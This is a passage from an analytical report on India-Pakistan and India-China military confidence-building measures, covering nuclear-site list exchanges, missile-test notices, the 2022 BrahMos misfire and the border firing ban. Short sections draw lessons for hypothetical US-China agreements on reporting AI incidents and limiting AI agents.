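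Neither side can check that the other's list is complete. In January 1992, a week after the first exchange, a news agency quoted unnamed Pakistani officials who said India had left out important sites. Mehmood argues that leaving a site out is not a breach, because each government may decide which sites to list. That is a generous reading, since the article tells each side to report "its nuclear installations and facilities". But the article does not say "all", and neither government has ever publicly accused the other of breaking it. According to the Stimson Center, the lists also omit newly built facilities. If so, the two governments exchange lists on the date the article sets but neglect its requirement to report changes.

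As far as outsiders know, India and Pakistan have also kept their promise not to attack each other's nuclear sites, which is harder to keep than the yearly exchange of lists. On 28 May 1998, shortly before its nuclear tests, Pakistan warned India not to attack its nuclear sites, citing intelligence reports of a joint raid with Israel. India replied that it stood by its agreements and named the 1988 pact. The Indian armed drone that may have come down on the Kirana Hills in May 2025 would not have broken the pact, which forbids only actions "aimed at" causing damage. Outsiders also don't know whether the hills are on Pakistan's list.

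### Exercises, tests and accidents

After the Brasstacks crisis, India and Pakistan agreed in 1991 to give each other advance notice of large exercises, but there appears to be no published record of how well the two armies have complied. The agreement was of little use in the 2001–02 stand-off, when both armies massed on purpose and each wanted the other to notice.

The 2005 agreement includes a form for giving notice of ballistic missile tests. An official enters the names of the two governments and the first and last days of the launch window. A printed sentence states that the launch site, impact area and flight path respect the agreed distances from the border. The form has no space for the name of the missile, the launch site or the target area. The foreign ministry sends it through the high commissions and treats it as confidential, while pilots and ships get the usual public warnings.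 The signed text from India's Ministry of External Affairs sets the distance between the impact area and the border at 75 kilometres. Summaries that give 70 probably rely on an unsigned copy, the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012).

Both countries usually send these notices, according to the Stimson Center. India sent none before it tested a submarine-launched missile in 2016, which caused resentment in Pakistan. The Stimson Center also faults both countries for not announcing tests of short-range missiles, though it says accounts differ on whether they announce them. The agreement sets no minimum range. Because the notices are confidential, outsiders cannot confirm what the two governments sent each other during 2025.

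The agreement, or the experience behind it, may have changed behaviour. During the stand-off of 2001–02, Pakistan tested three types of missile in quick succession and alarmed governments well beyond the region. Neither country tested missiles in the aftermath of the Mumbai attacks of 2008 or the Balakot crisis of 2019, though the Stimson Center doubts that the agreement was the reason.

The 2007 agreement requires each country to tell the other immediately about an accident "relating to nuclear weapons" that could cause radioactive fallout with consequences for both, or create a risk of nuclear war. After such an accident, each must also act in ways that are hard to misread. Neither government has reported such an accident, so the agreement remains untested.

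It is unclear whether the 2007 agreement is still in force. It lasts five years at a time, and both governments must consent to each extension. They extended it in 2012 and again in 2017, the second time until 2022, according to *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Dawn reported, a day after the previous term ran out, that Pakistan had proposed the 2017 extension a few weeks ahead and India had accepted by diplomatic note. No announcement of a 2022 extension has come to light. The two governments may have renewed the agreement without announcing it, and the Stimson Center still counted it among the existing measures in 2024. If they did renew it, the current term ends in February 2027.

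| Agreement | What prompts the notice | What the sender reveals | Renewal | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installations, 1988 | The calendar, or a change of sites | Rough positions of the sites it lists | No expiry date | 35 yearly exchanges without a break |
| Missile tests, 2005 | A planned ballistic missile test | The days of the launch window | Automatic, every five years | Mostly kept, with some tests unannounced |
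| Nuclear weapon accidents, 2007 | An accident | What went wrong with a nuclear weapon | Both must agree, every five years | No known use; no announced renewal in 2022 |

### Why the lists kept coming

The 1988 pact is easy to keep partly because the date for exchanging lists is fixed, and partly because both sides hand theirs over at the same moment, so neither has to go first. In their Stanley Center paper, the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar and the Indian scholar Ruhee Neog say the pact is also easy to keep because of its narrow scope, and warn that adding more to it could ruin it.

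Toby Dalton, whom the Stimson Center quotes, thinks "the banality of this exchange" suggests that it has little practical meaning for peace today. Sceptics reply that the pact lasted because it required so little, and the two governments' failure to agree on a version that required more supports them. In January 1994 and again in October 1998, India proposed extending the pact to cities and economic targets. According to Mehmood, Pakistan refused because its army is much weaker than India's and it relies on the threat of striking such targets to deter an invasion. Pakistan's own cities lie close to the border, so in 1994 it asked India to pull back troops, long-range artillery and deep-strike aircraft in return. India did not accept.

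But some measures that place little burden on either side have worked better than others. The foreign secretaries' hotline takes almost no effort to use, yet neither side is known to have used it in a crisis. India gave no notice of its 2016 submarine missile test, though a single sheet of paper would have been enough. Both measures required an official to decide to act at an awkward moment, whereas the yearly exchange on 1 January requires no such decision. With so few cases this is only a reasonable guess, but the light burden seems to explain why the two governments could sign the pact at all, and the fixed date helps explain why they have never missed a year.

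The promise in the pact also mattered more in 1988 than it appears to now. At the time, both countries kept the air defences around their nuclear plants on high alert, and Mehmood thinks the agreement encouraged them to lower the alert level and spend less.

### The missile that landed at Mian Channu

At 6:43 pm Pakistani time on 9 March 2022, operators at the Pakistan Air Force's air defence centre detected an object over India, near the town of Sirsa, 104 kilometres from the border. It was heading south-west at more than twice the speed of sound. After 70 or 80 kilometres it turned north-west, and it crossed into Pakistan three minutes after the operators had first detected it. It flew another 124 kilometres and crashed at 6:50 near Mian Channu, a small city in Punjab, damaging some buildings but killing nobody. The times come from Pakistani officers' public statements, which the Federation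 of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) compares with videos, maps and Indian press reports.

The missile was flying at about 40,000 feet. Two air routes were in use at the time, and airliners were between 35,000 and 42,000 feet, according to a Pakistani military briefing reported in Dawn. India had issued no warning to pilots.

Neither government named the missile at first. The Federation of American Scientists concluded from its speed, its range and the debris that it was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia.

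India and Pakistan disagree about where the missile was launched. Indian officials say it was launched near Ambala, nearly 175 kilometres from where Pakistan's radar first detected it, near Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists thinks Ambala more likely, because there is a known BrahMos base near there and none near Sirsa. If so, Pakistan's operators missed the first part of the flight. They also thought the missile had been heading for an Indian firing range before it turned. Indian defence sources said that it had followed the route it would take in a war, although "certain factors" had kept any target out of danger. This may be because the crew had loaded a wartime route without choosing a target.

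The operators had less than four minutes between the border crossing and the crash to judge whether a single missile was the start of an attack. The air force did not try to shoot it down, and officers said afterwards that their peacetime procedures differ from their wartime ones. Pakistan then reportedly grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and put its frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, mentions later reports that Pakistan prepared a retaliatory strike but held back. In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, the political scientist Christopher Clary suggests that Pakistan responded only with public derision because it found no warhead and no serious damage at the crash site.

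Other evidence pointed to an accident. Frank O'Donnell, a specialist on South Asian nuclear forces, noted in *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* (South Asian Voices) that Indian forces had made no matching movements and there was no unusual radio traffic. Such signs would have been much harder to read during a crisis. In February 2019, when Pakistan was holding a captured Indian pilot, India reportedly threatened to fire missiles unless Pakistan returned him, so a stray missile that week would have looked like India carrying out the threat.

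A Soviet missile strayed into China in September 1986, so there was at least one earlier case of a nuclear power accidentally firing a missile into another's territory. Clary thought the 2022 case might be the first.

### Two days of silence

India said nothing in public on 9 or 10 March. On the evening of the 10th, Pakistan's military spokesman described the flight to the press, called the object "certainly unarmed" and said it was for the Indians to explain what had happened. The next day, in a statement of about 75 words, India's defence ministry blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced an inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the missile had been launched at around 7 pm and that "it was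 later learnt" that it had landed in Pakistan, according to Rediff (2022). The Wire noted that he did not name the missile, the launch site or the service responsible.

Pakistani officials said that India had not used the military hotlines. India's foreign secretary also did not call his Pakistani counterpart on the line the two share. The Stimson Center calls this a missed opportunity, since a call could have helped refute the idea that India fired the missile on purpose.

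Clary offers two possible reasons for the delay. Indian officials may have hoped that Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the debris, since no country wants a rival to take its technology apart. Or they may not have known where the missile had gone, as Singh's words suggest, though he never said how long they took to find out. Neither reason applied after Pakistan's briefing on 10 March, but India did not comment until the next day.

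Export sales may also have influenced how India explained the accident. Six weeks earlier, India had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, its largest arms export contract. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this gave India a financial reason to blame human error rather than a technical fault. Indian officials later told reporters about possible lapses by a group captain and a few others. But India's first official statement blamed a technical malfunction, which was the worse explanation for sales, so concern about exports cannot explain everything India said.

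According to Indian defence sources, a launch required someone to get past mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes. In August 2022 the Indian Air Force announced that its inquiry had found three officers at fault for departing from standard procedures, and that the government had dismissed them.

On 12 March Pakistan summoned India's chargé d'affaires, demanded a joint investigation and published its questions in the Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022). It asked what type of missile this was, what path it had taken, and whether it had a self-destruct mechanism, which the BrahMos apparently lacks. It also asked whether India keeps missiles ready to launch while technicians work on them, whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been in control of the missile, and why India had admitted the launch only after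 Pakistan announced it. India never agreed to a joint investigation, and Pakistan could not tell from the dismissal of three officers whether the missiles in the other depots were any safer.

Pakistan's bases reportedly stayed on alert until the afternoon of 14 March, three days after India's admission. The Indian statement contained almost nothing that Pakistani officers could check against their own radar tracks.

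### Why the agreements did not apply

The 1988 pact did not apply because the missile landed nowhere near a nuclear site. The 2005 agreement covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, contrasts India's 48 hours of silence with the 72 hours' notice that the 2005 agreement requires, but India had no duty to give notice for a cruise missile and could not have given advance notice of an accidental launch.

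The negotiators deliberately left cruise missiles out of the 2005 agreement. Arms Control Today's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact* quotes a Pakistani embassy official who attributed the limits to "mutual reservations" and hoped to work towards wider commitments. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile less than two months before the signing. India tested two surface-to-air missiles, which the agreement also excludes, on the day of the signing. Each country thus kept a type of weapon it was developing out of the agreement, and the missile fired by mistake in 2022 was a cruise missile.

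The 2007 agreement covers only accidents "relating to nuclear weapons". American air force intelligence lists the BrahMos as a conventional missile, though a Pakistani official told Reuters that it could carry a nuclear warhead. Pakistan might have argued that any missile flying towards a nuclear-armed neighbour creates a risk of nuclear war. India could have replied that this missile had no warhead, and that the agreement's term had ended seventeen days earlier.

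The 1991 agreement on airspace came closest to covering the accident. Clary thinks that India, by staying silent for two days, broke the agreement's rule that a government must report accidental violations "without delay". That duty depends on where the intruding object went, which helps explain how an agreement written for aircraft could cover a missile.

Specialists have since proposed several changes. Cervasio and colleagues would add cruise and hypersonic missile tests, accidents and cyberattacks to the existing agreements, and would have Indian and Pakistani experts monitor the two governments' compliance. *Accidental/Inadvertent Indian Missile Launch and Procedural Arms Control in South Asia* tests five measures against the 2022 misfire, including notices of incidents and training. Clary suggests that both countries set their missiles by default to land in empty areas such as the Thar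 desert, much as the United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to aim their long-range missiles at the open ocean. This would limit the damage from an accidental launch even if the country responsible did not report it.

### The same gaps in an agreement on AI

Suppose that the United States and China agree to report accidents involving AI models above a certain size. A year later, a much smaller model running an American shipping company's scheduling software wipes the records of a Chinese port. American officials know about it within a day, but their lawyers advise them that they have no duty to report it because the agreement does not mention small models. The negotiators had chosen the threshold to cover the models that worried them at the time, much as India and Pakistan wrote their 2005 rules for ballistic missiles.

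A rule based on effects would stay useful for longer. Each government could promise to report any software from its territory that entered or damaged the other country's systems without anyone ordering it to. But both governments also enter each other's systems on purpose, and neither will promise to report its own spying. The duty would therefore cover only unintended intrusions, and often only the sender would know whether an intrusion was intended.

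After an AI accident, a company might stay silent for reasons like those India may have had. It might fear losing sales, or fear that a full explanation would reveal how its model works. It might also not know what its agent had done, just as the Indian crew may not have known where their missile had landed. India admitted the launch only after Pakistan had shown the press a radar track and a wreck. An AI agent that copies files may leave its victim with no such evidence, so the company could be more tempted to stay quiet.

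Officials have less reason to wait if they are allowed to send an incomplete notice. India could have told Pakistan within the hour that it had mistakenly fired a missile with no warhead at about 7 pm and did not yet know where it had come down. This would have been too late to help the operators watching the screen, but it might have shortened the alert. For the same reason, the notice in the Ningbo example has a line for what the sender does not know.

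The two governments could also exchange reports on a fixed date, as India and Pakistan do with their lists of nuclear sites. On the first of every month, each would send the other a form listing its AI incidents, even when there was nothing to list. Officials would have to ask the companies every month, and anyone who wanted to hide an accident would have to sign a false statement, which is harder than saying nothing. The form would be too slow for emergencies, and an official misled by a company could unknowingly sign a false one. Officials would also report only the kinds of incident the form covered. India sent Pakistan its list of nuclear sites on time on 1 January 2022, but that list did not cover the missile India fired by mistake nine weeks later.

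## Limits on forces along the India-China line

A limit on forces, unlike a hotline or a notice, does not require anyone to send a message in a crisis. India and China, which dispute the course of their frontier, have relied on such limits more than India and Pakistan have. Indian and Chinese soldiers have mostly kept the rule against shooting, even in June 2020, when at least 24 of them died in a fight with rocks and clubs. The two governments never set a number for the troop limit, and by late 2023 each had more than 50,000 soldiers on the western part of the frontier.

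### What the two armies promised

The 1993 agreement grew out of a stand-off between Indian and Chinese soldiers, who had faced each other since 1987 in the Sumdorong Chu valley, near Tawang in the east. Nobody could settle who was trespassing because the two governments disagreed about where the line ran there. India wrote the first draft of the agreement in 1992. *India's negotiations with China*, a book extract by the former Indian foreign secretary Vijay Gokhale, recounts that China wanted the agreement to mention the line of 7 November 1959, which India had always rejected. The negotiators resolved this by promising to check disputed segments jointly, which implied that India did not accept China's version.

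Under the 1993 text in PA-X, soldiers who cross the line must go back as soon as the other side cautions them. This works where both patrols know where the line is, but where they don't, each can caution the other and wait for it to leave.

In 1996 the two governments agreed to more detailed limits. Neither side would hold exercises of more than a division close to the line, and each would announce exercises of more than a brigade. They listed the weapons to reduce, including tanks, heavy guns and missiles, and agreed to keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from the line. Neither side would open fire, set off explosives or hunt with guns within two kilometres of the line, except for practice on small-arms ranges.

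Most of the practical instructions came in *Modalities for the Implementation of Confidence Building Measures in the Military Field* (2005). The governments defined a division as about 15,000 troops and a brigade group as about 5,000. An army planning an exercise with more than one brigade group had to tell the other 15 days ahead, at a meeting of local officers, and give the exercise's type, length, area and units. Patrols that met face to face had to stop, advance no further and return to their bases. They could not use or threaten force, or leave marks or signs on the spot.

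The 2013 agreement also followed a stand-off, which began that April when Chinese troops pitched tents at Depsang, in Ladakh, according to Rediff (2013). They left after India agreed to destroy some military structures near Chumar, about 250 kilometres to the south, according to the encyclopedia entry *Line of Actual Control*. Six months later the governments signed the *Border Defence Cooperation Agreement between India and China* (2013), promising in its preamble not to "seek unilateral superiority". Besides banning the tailing of patrols, the agreement required troops who met where the line was unclear to prevent an exchange of fire.

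### Why the map exchange stopped

In 1996 the two governments recognised that some of these rules would work fully only once both sides agreed on where the line ran, so they promised to exchange maps. They began with the middle sector, where they differed least, and finished exchanging maps of it by March 2002. In June 2002 each side showed the other its map of the western sector, which includes Ladakh. They never formally exchanged those maps or showed each other maps of the east.

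Gokhale says India tried to restart the work and China refused. Some experts blame both governments for drawing the largest claims they could. One press account says the short viewing in June 2002 revealed many more points of disagreement than expected. No Chinese source has clearly explained the decision. *Stabilizing the Border* (Gokhale, 2023) says the two sides suspended the work in spring 2003 and turned to political talks on the whole boundary, while Telangana Today (2026) dates the collapse to 2004.

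Without the maps, almost every rule lost part of its meaning. If India's version of the line runs six kilometres east of China's in some valley, the two armies are most likely to meet on the ground in between. An engineer who blasts rock midway between the two lines is three kilometres from each, so the two-kilometre ban does not apply to him on either map.

| Rule | Agreed in | What both sides must already agree on |
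|---|---|---|
| Go back when the other side cautions you | 1993 | Which side of the line you are on |
| Keep forces below agreed ceilings | 1993, 1996 | The ceilings, the zones and the line |
| No firing or blasting within two kilometres of the line | 1996 | Where the line runs |
| No exercises of more than about 15,000 troops close to the line | 1996, 2005 | Where the line runs, and how near is "close" |
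| When patrols meet, stop, use no force and return to base | 2005 | Nothing |
| Do not tail patrols where the line is unclear | 2013 | Which places are unclear |

Unlike the other limits, the 2005 rule for patrols that meet can be followed without a map, because soldiers can see when they have met another patrol. The 2013 rule on tailing applies only where the line is unclear, and a government can deny that a place is unclear. After the deaths at Galwan in 2020, China claimed the valley, and India replied that its position there had been clear for decades. The two governments had reportedly identified eight disputed pockets in the 1990s, but they never published a list.

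### What the counts of incursions show

India and China had no major stand-off on the line for most of the twenty years after 1993. Gokhale thinks the agreements worked satisfactorily while the two armies were roughly equal. Each army knew the other's usual patrol routes, avoided contact where it could, and set up no new posts in disputed pockets. From about 2007 China's patrols pushed further forward, and new roads let its army reach the line faster and in greater numbers. Shivshankar Menon, who led the 1993 negotiations for India, wrote in 2021 that incidents officials once handled quietly had become more frequent and more public.

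Brethouwer, Fokkink and colleagues (2022), in *Rising tension in the Himalayas*, tried to measure the change. They searched press archives for Chinese entries, on foot, by vehicle or by air, into Indian or disputed territory. They kept only incidents that several independent outlets had documented, and left out any that only the Indian government had reported. They mapped each incident by the nearest village, base or landmark, a method they think is accurate to within a few kilometres. The search found about 120 incidents from 2006 to 2020, or about eight a year.

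Indian government figures, from the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, average 334 Chinese incursions a year up to 2019. They include traces that no newspaper would report, such as food cans left by a Chinese patrol.

| Year | Indian government's count | Incidents verified in the press |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 140 | 1 |
| 2011 | 213 | 6 |
| 2012 | 426 | 6 |
| 2014 | 460 | 14 |
| 2016 | 273 | 9 |
| 2018 | 326 | 18 |
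| 2019 | 663 | 3 |
| 2020 | not published | 14 |

The official count of incidents doubled in 2012 and never returned to its 2011 level after the 2013 agreement. It peaked at 663 in 2019, the year before the deaths at Galwan, but the press reported almost none of them. Narendra Modi and Xi Jinping were holding friendly informal meetings at the time, and the head of the border police described the frontier as peaceful. Brethouwer and colleagues think the officials' efforts to play the situation down worked. As a result, the public had little warning.

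These figures have a bias that no statistical method can remove. India counts Chinese patrols on ground that China considers its own, and there is no comparable Chinese count of Indian patrols. Brethouwer and colleagues left out Indian entries because usually only Chinese state media report them. The official count can also rise when India sends out more patrols or installs better cameras, because it then detects more of the Chinese patrols that were already taking place.

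The locations of the incidents are firmer evidence than their number. Nearly the whole dispute takes place in thirteen places, six in the west, six in the east and one in the middle. Incursions in the west did not predict incursions in the east, although a major incident raised tension along the entire line for years. Brethouwer and colleagues also applied game theory and concluded that China planned its western incursions strategically, perhaps to gain permanent control of particular areas. They suggest that agreeing on a few of the contested places could defuse much of the conflict, even if the rest of the boundary stayed unsettled.

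### The summer of 2020

In the spring of 2020, Chinese troops moved forward at several points in Ladakh. That June, War on the Rocks' *Tension High, Altitude Higher* cited Indian reports of hundreds or even thousands of them digging positions on India's side of the line. *A Military Analysis of the Sino–Indian Border Clashes*, from the British defence institute RUSI, mentions a reported 5,000 near Galwan and Demchok.

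India said China had broken the agreements and, in a statement quoted in The Wire's *Behind the Modi Government's Doublespeak on Ladakh, a Refusal to Acknowledge Reality*, blamed "unilateral attempts" to change the situation on the ground. But it was hard to name a numerical limit that China had exceeded. The 15-day notice requirement applied to exercises of more than about 5,000 troops, and an army can put that many soldiers on a frontier without calling it an exercise. There were no troop ceilings. In 1993 the two governments had promised to keep forces to a "minimum level", but either can say that whatever it has there is the minimum it needs.

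On 6 June senior commanders agreed to pull back. On the night of 15 June Indian and Chinese soldiers fought for hours near an icy river in the Galwan valley, with rocks, clubs and their hands. India said the Chinese had tried to put up a structure on the Indian side of the line after agreeing to withdraw, and had planned the violence. China said Indian soldiers had crossed the line and attacked first. India reported 20 dead. China did not report its losses until the following February, when it acknowledged four deaths. Brethouwer and colleagues cite a Time magazine estimate of 35.

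Nobody is known to have fired a shot. Brethouwer and colleagues describe the patrols as unarmed, but India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said at the time that the Indian soldiers had carried guns and, following long practice under the 1996 and 2005 agreements, had not used them. He was answering critics at home who asked why the army had sent men out defenceless. His account fits the agreements better, since they forbid opening fire but not carrying weapons.

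The restraint weakened that summer. Indian newspapers reported a few days after the clash that commanders could now allow their men to fire in extraordinary circumstances. On 7 September soldiers fired into the air on heights south of Pangong lake that Indian troops had seized the week before. These were the first shots on the line that both governments had acknowledged since 1975, when four Indian soldiers died in an ambush in the east. Each government said the other's troops had fired. Nobody was hurt, and two weeks later commanders from both sides promised to stop sending more troops to the front line.

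### Why the firing ban held and the ceilings failed

Soldiers can tell when someone has broken the ban on firing, because a shot carries across a valley and everyone present hears it. The army that fired also knows that the other army knows. Because the ban covers every shot, negotiators did not have to bargain over a permitted number. Since 2005 the rule has applied wherever two patrols meet, as well as within two kilometres of the undemarcated line.

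The ceilings had none of these advantages. In 1994 and 1995 Indian and Chinese experts discussed the principle of "mutual and equal security", which was supposed to govern the reductions, but they could not agree on what it meant because the terrain differs on the two sides of the line. The land near the line on the Chinese side is a high, fairly flat plateau, where troops live at altitude and trucks can drive along the frontier. On the Indian side, steep valleys run down from the watershed, landslides cut the roads, and moving from one valley to the next can mean a long detour.

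If both armies had moved 10,000 soldiers back a hundred kilometres, the Chinese soldiers would still have been on the plateau, used to the thin air, and could have returned within a day or two. Many of the Indian soldiers would have been far lower down and would have had to adjust to the altitude again before they could fight. India therefore told China that equal numbers would be unfair, and in 1996 the two governments agreed to take into account terrain, roads and the time needed to bring troops back. Nobody turned these factors into figures. Gokhale finds no sign of serious discussion after 1998, the year India tested nuclear weapons and named China as a reason.

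Officials concentrated instead on what patrols should do when they met. They could make progress on that, but focusing on patrols left the number of troops behind them free to grow. Gokhale considers this the central mistake because short-term management crowded out the measures that would have reduced the danger. His criticism is convincing, but he does not say what formula for troop ceilings China would have accepted.

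Indian and Chinese soldiers were already in the habit of not shooting at each other when their governments wrote down the firing ban in 1996. They had gone two decades without a fatal shooting, and they had not fired at Sumdorong Chu. A sceptic would say the agreement merely recorded this habit, which existed because neither government wanted a war over empty mountains. But a written rule helps a lieutenant who has been hit with a rock at night and has a rifle on his shoulder, because he knows what he will have to answer for. Jaishankar cited the agreements as well as the habit when he explained why Indian soldiers had held their fire.

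### Whether the ban helped to cause the brawl

Hundreds of soldiers on each side are thought to have fought at Galwan. If one of them had fired, others would have fired back, and troops in the posts behind them could have joined in with machine guns and mortars within minutes. The ban very probably kept the death toll lower that night, and it left the two governments with a problem they could still handle through commanders' meetings.

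But soldiers who do not expect to be shot may be more willing to shove. From 2013 Chinese patrols used stones and nail-studded clubs, according to Gokhale, and pushing matches became an ordinary way to contest a ridge. The ban on firing removed the threat of gunfire, which would have deterred both armies from such contests. The seat-belt objection applies here too, and the effect was visible over seven years.

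The ban on guns was meant to work alongside a broader rule, agreed in 2005, that forbade any use of force when patrols met, so the men with clubs were also breaking the agreement. Soldiers obeyed the ban on firearms but not the ban on other force. One reason may be that hand-to-hand force has no clear starting point. A soldier blocks a path, someone leans on him, someone pushes, and a week later both patrols arrive with sticks. No single step is as unmistakable as firing a gun. Firstpost says the negotiators evidently did not foresee soldiers deliberately using blunt weapons to kill.

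The ban therefore seems to have made fights more common but less deadly. Whether it reduced deaths overall depends on what would have happened without it. The nearest comparison is the Line of Control, where Indian and Pakistani soldiers have killed far more of each other with guns and artillery. Keeping the patrols apart would have been a better remedy for Galwan, and the Indian and Chinese armies tried that next.

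### Buffer zones and the patrols of 2024

Between July 2020 and September 2022, the Indian and Chinese armies pulled back from each other at five places in Ladakh, including Galwan and the shores of Pangong lake, and turned the ground between them into buffer zones. By December 2023 they had held twenty rounds of talks since the Galwan clash, according to Gokhale, but had not separated their forces anywhere else.

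Unlike the ceilings, the buffer zones set the permitted number of patrols at zero and cover a small area, where a lookout or a camera can spot anyone who enters. There have been no reports of another deadly clash in any of them. However, negotiators had to place each zone without agreeing on where the line runs. Indian critics say that India used to patrol much of the closed ground. Gokhale warns against ending up with zones only on the Indian side, and recommends that each one span both versions of the line. He would also let both armies send in patrols at agreed times, so that neither loses its claim by staying away.

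The zones also do not limit the forces behind them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank whose satellite work Gokhale uses, found a new Chinese divisional headquarters and garrison about six kilometres from the line near Pangong. Both remained after the troops on the lake shore had left, and China was building a large bridge across the lake. In December 2022 the two armies fought again at Yangtse, near Tawang, causing injuries but no deaths. Indian troops held the ridge there, but China's roads let its soldiers arrive quickly in large numbers.

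Depsang and Demchok, in Ladakh, took longer to settle. In October 2024 India announced an agreement on patrolling there, and over the following weeks soldiers from both sides took down their forward camps and resumed patrols. The governments did not publish the text, so outsiders don't know how often each side may patrol or whether it must tell the other beforehand. The arrangement ended the worst of the confrontation but did not reduce the total number of troops. At that point the armies had completed only the first of the three steps Indian officials describe, which are to separate, lower their readiness, and send the extra troops home.

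### Talks on the boundary, and new face-offs in the east

Manoj Joshi, an Indian analyst, describes two tracks that India and China have followed since the 1950s. On one they try to settle the boundary, and on the other they postpone a settlement and manage the frontier. Joshi places the agreements since 1993 on the second track. In August 2025 the two governments moved slightly back towards the first by setting up an expert group to look for an "early harvest", a section of the boundary that they could settle before the rest. They also agreed that generals would meet regularly for the eastern and middle sectors, as they already did for the western one.

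A year later, on 25 August, India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed boundary delimitation in Beijing and reached an eight-point consensus. Open Magazine's *Beyond the LAC* (2026) explains delimitation as agreeing on a boundary on maps before marking it on the ground. This is harder than the exchange the two countries abandoned in 2003, in which each side only had to show where it thought the other's soldiers should stop. The next round is due in India in 2027.

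By then a dispute had begun in the east. On 10 July a committee from a regional party, the People's Party of Arunachal, visited Taksing, a remote border settlement in Arunachal Pradesh, and alleged a Chinese encroachment. On 13 August the Indian army replied that India had lost no territory and held all its posts, according to Prabhasakshi's *Vanakkam Poorvottar* (2026), a Hindi news report. *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) reports that local people had seen Chinese troops and graffiti since July. If Chinese patrols painted the graffiti where they had met Indian patrols, they broke the 2005 rule against leaving marks.

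The Indian government said little until 22 October, when Shatrujeet Kapur, who was about to retire as head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, told his men that face-offs had happened at several places in Arunachal Pradesh and that "it still continues". Prokerala's *'No specific incident'* (2026) reports the remark and quotes unnamed sources who said he had meant only routine preparedness. Sanjay Kulkarni, a retired general, denied any confrontation in Prokerala's *Army veteran questions context of ITBP chief's remarks on 'border clashes'* (2026). The state's chief minister called the incidents "transgression, not intrusion" and said Indian soldiers also cross to the other side, according to Sultan's *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs 'transgression, not intrusion'* (2026).

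India's foreign ministry acknowledged on 23 October that there had been friction. It said trouble arises when Chinese forces "diverge from established patrolling patterns", according to Free Press Journal's *India-China Military Talks Focus On Resolving Outstanding Border Issues, Says MEA* (2026). Three days later, China's foreign ministry said its side had strictly followed the routines both countries accept. Both governments were appealing to the accustomed patrol routes, which they use in place of an agreed map. Nobody has published those routes, so nobody outside the two armies can judge who left them.

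One of the places Kapur meant was Maja, a post near Taksing. India had recently standardised the names of Maja and 26 other places on its official maps, and Deshpande (2026), in *India and China Hold the Line*, thinks doing this unilaterally may have given China a reason to test it.

The generals' meetings that the governments had agreed on in August 2025 began in the east on 6 September 2026, two months after the first reports from Taksing and less than a week before Xi Jinping arrived in New Delhi for a summit. Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks* (2026) reports that the commanders talked again in November, for nearly ten days, to ease the tension before winter. A source told Bhattacharjya that "de-escalation was visible", although neither army has announced any terms. On 5 December villagers near Taksing were still saying that Chinese troops had taken their grazing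 grounds and that they could not fetch their yaks, but *'We Want To Take Our Land Back'* (Mehta, 2026) notes that nobody has verified this.

The accounts from both governments mention no deaths or gunfire in these months, which is a better result than in 2020. The approaching summit also gave both governments a strong reason to keep things calm, so it is unclear how much the agreements contributed.

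### What makes a limit work

China has also kept a troop limit with Russia. In 1997 the two countries agreed to cap soldiers, aircraft and weapons in a 100-kilometre zone along their border, which Gokhale regards as the foundation of a stable frontier. They had by then settled most of the line, the ground was similar on both sides, and each side knew the zone's boundaries and could count the tanks inside. Gokhale also stresses that political trust came before the reductions, which supports the sceptics. Even with that trust, the armies needed a defined zone to know which tanks to count.

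India and China had no agreed line to measure from, no figure to check and no zones with known edges. The firing ban and the buffer zones succeeded because a limit of zero does not depend on how many troops or guns each side had before, and because the two armies could agree on the edges of a small enough area without settling the rest of the frontier.

A limit on AI could fail as the ceilings did. Suppose the United States and China promised to keep the AI agents that probe each other's power grids to the minimum compatible with good relations. Neither government would say how many agents it has now, and neither could count the other's. They might do better to name a hundred hospitals and dams and agree that neither side's agents will enter their control systems. A dam's operators can see an unauthorized login, but they may not be able to tell who was behind it, whereas at Galwan it was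 clear which side a soldier belonged to. Some governments would also hesitate to give a rival a list of the places they most want to protect.

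## The ceasefire on the Line of Control

As far as outsiders know, no Indian or Chinese soldier has died from gunfire on their frontier since 1975. In November 2003 India and Pakistan agreed to the same limit, no firing, on the Line of Control. India counted four Pakistani violations the next year. It counted 5,133 in 2020, about fourteen a day, and one in 2022.

The two armies were bound by much the same promise in all three years, so its wording cannot explain the difference between those years. The ceasefire is therefore a good test of the sceptics' view that political decisions determine whether a measure works.

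### One promise, renewed four times

The Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations agreed on the ceasefire by telephone in 2003. They announced a return to it in January 2013, December 2013 and May 2018. In a joint statement on 25 February 2021, they promised "strict observance" of the ceasefire and their other agreements, on the Line of Control and everywhere else along the front, according to *The 2021 India-Pakistan Ceasefire* (Clary 2024).

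None of these ceasefires is a signed agreement, and none defines a violation or sets out how the injured side may respond. Pakistan asked India to formalise the 2003 understanding, but India had not replied by 2017. Jacob gathered from Indian officials that they feared a formal agreement would stop India from responding with force if militants kept crossing the line.

No neutral party reports publicly on the line either. The United Nations has military observers in Kashmir but keeps their tally confidential, and India holds that the 1972 agreement ended the UN's role there.

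### What each side counts

Each government counts only the other's violations. A violation is an episode of firing, and a single shot does not qualify. Jacob explains that one violation can include thousands of rounds from rifles, mortars and artillery, at several posts, if the firing follows from one initial breach within twenty-four hours. So a short exchange of rifle fire and a day of shelling may each count as one violation. Officers also don't report everything to their headquarters, and they may exaggerate or understate an incident to suit themselves.

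| Year | Pakistani violations, by India's count | Indian violations, by Pakistan's count |
|---|---|---|
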